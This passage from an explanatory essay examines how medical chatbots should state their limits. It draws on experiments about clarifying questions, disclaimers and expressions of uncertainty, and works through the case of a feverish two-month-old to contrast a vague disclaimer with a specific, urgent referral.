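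| | Replied at once | Asked two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, though they didn't report trusting it more. They then checked its replies less. They were most easily misled on the subject they had been asked about, accepting 60% of replies with a flaw there and 43% of replies with a flaw elsewhere. In the smart lock case, someone who had just told the assistant that they wanted to fit the lock themselves got a plan for doing so, and was more likely to miss that the lock would arrive too late.

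Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because replies after questions matched people's stated preferences, while the other group got options picked at random. Zheng and colleagues also planted the same number of mistakes in both groups, whereas in real use a chatbot that asks good questions should make fewer. The experiment therefore measures how well people catch the mistakes that remain, not whether asking does more good than harm overall. Asking almost certainly does more good than harm for symptoms, where the chatbot otherwise lacks the facts it needs. But the finding matters more now that, by OpenAI's account, newer models ask follow-up questions far more often.

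After the task, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked people whether they had spotted it. Those who said they had noticed the specific problem accepted the flawed paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). People's memories of their own suspicions are unreliable once they know the answer, but this is the best available hint about what a general disclaimer can achieve. Even if a disclaimer makes readers vaguely suspicious, that doesn't seem to change what they accept.

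One simple remedy would be for the chatbot to repeat the fact it asked for next to the advice that depends on it, as in "because he is two months old", so that a parent can see whether the reply used the right age. Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

### A two-month-old with a fever

The evidence for telling users whom to consult, and how soon, is less direct than the evidence for the other ways of stating limits. Parents in the Chinese vaccine trial and patients in the Chinese hospital experiment seem to have acted on a chatbot's specific directions, but neither study compared a specific referral with a vague one.

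A case with a clear right answer shows the difference. Suppose a mother writes at ten at night that her two-month-old son has a temperature of 38.4 °C and is feeding normally, and asks whether she can let him sleep. The NHS in Britain and the American Academy of Pediatrics tell parents to get medical advice urgently when a baby under three months has a temperature of 38 °C or more, because babies that young can have a serious infection with few other signs. Here are two invented replies.

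| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare disclaimer | Fevers are common in babies and usually come from a mild virus. Dress him lightly, offer feeds often and keep an eye on him. I'm an AI, not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional if you're concerned. |
| Specific limit, referral and one question | Please don't wait until morning. Because he is only two months old, a temperature of 38 °C or more needs urgent medical assessment, even if he is feeding well. I can't rule out a serious infection from a description. Ring your doctor's out-of-hours line now, or 111 in the UK. If nobody can arrange for him to be seen tonight, take him to an emergency department. Is he hard to wake, struggling to breathe or blue around the lips? If so, call an ambulance instead. |

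The disclaimer in the first reply is accurate, but so general that it could equally follow an answer about nappy rash. The reply mentions a healthcare professional only "if you're concerned", which leaves the mother to make the decision she had asked for help with. If she was inclined to let him sleep, nothing in the reply would stop her. GPT-4o's reassuring reply about the headache in the Oxford trial had the same fault.

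The second reply states a limit that matters to this baby, that a description can't rule out an infection, and names the people who can. It also repeats his age next to the advice, so the mother would notice if the chatbot had misread two months as two years. The question comes after the referral so that a mother who puts down the phone to deal with a crying baby already knows she has to ring someone. Her answer changes only whether she calls a doctor or an ambulance.

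If she had written "my baby" without an age, the chatbot should first ask for the age, because the advice depends on it. A two-year-old with the same temperature who is drinking and playing can usually stay at home, but a baby under three months needs a doctor tonight. A cautious chatbot would include this advice in the same message as the question, so that she has it even if she doesn't reply.

The second reply rightly leaves out "I'm not sure". The chatbot can't determine whether this baby has an infection, but the official advice on what to do when that is uncertain is clear. Hedging that advice ("I'm not certain, but he may need a doctor") could lead her to discount the sentence she most needs to follow, as some people discounted correct answers in the 2024 experiment.

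### People with no doctor to ask

The most serious objection to warnings of any kind is that they make people reject good advice, and that this does the most harm to those with nobody else to ask. The experiments support the first claim. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 of 100 questions and expresses impersonal doubt on all of them. If people reacted as they did in the 2024 experiment, they would get about 10 more questions wrong where the chatbot was right, and avoid only 1 or 2 more of its mistakes. First-person doubt would do less damage, with roughly 3 correct answers lost for each mistake avoided. As chatbots become more accurate, a warning on every answer will lose more correct answers for each mistake it helps people avoid.

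The second half is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. In the 2024 experiment, people were more likely to search the internet themselves when an answer expressed doubt in the first person (34.1%) than when it expressed no doubt (23.0%). Such doubt is useful to people who have somewhere else to look, but those who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a visit may have already ruled out consulting a healthcare professional.

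But people without a regular doctor also lose most when the advice is wrong, because they have nobody to correct it. Dropping the warnings would make them less likely to ignore good advice but more likely to follow bad advice. They need rarer, more precise warnings, which are possible only if a model can distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones. The wide range of guessing rates suggests that some models do this far better than others.

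Researchers disagree about whether to make such statements compulsory. Sharma and colleagues want every company to be required to include disclaimers. Kim and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, advise regulators against blanket requirements on expressing uncertainty until there is more research. The second position has better support at present, because Kim and colleagues measured how expressing uncertainty affected people's answers and found drawbacks as well as benefits. That position doesn't count against narrower rules such as California's, because stopping an AI product from posing as a licensed human doesn't deprive anyone of good advice.

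Referrals can cause problems too. ChatGPT Health often gave advice that was too urgent, and each time this may mean a bill or a lost day's pay for an uninsured family. After two unnecessary trips, the parents may ignore a third warning, which could be about the baby. A chatbot can reduce this risk by telling people clearly when they can wait and what would change that. For the two-year-old, it might say that she can stay at home tonight, and that her father should ring a nurse if she stops drinking or becomes hard to wake.

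When a child does have to be seen, the chatbot has to name somewhere the family can go. A mother in the United States without insurance may not know that the law obliges nearly every hospital emergency department to examine her baby whether or not she can pay, though a bill may follow. "See your paediatrician" is no use to her if she doesn't have one, but she can use the address of the nearest emergency department or the number of a free nurse line at ten at night.
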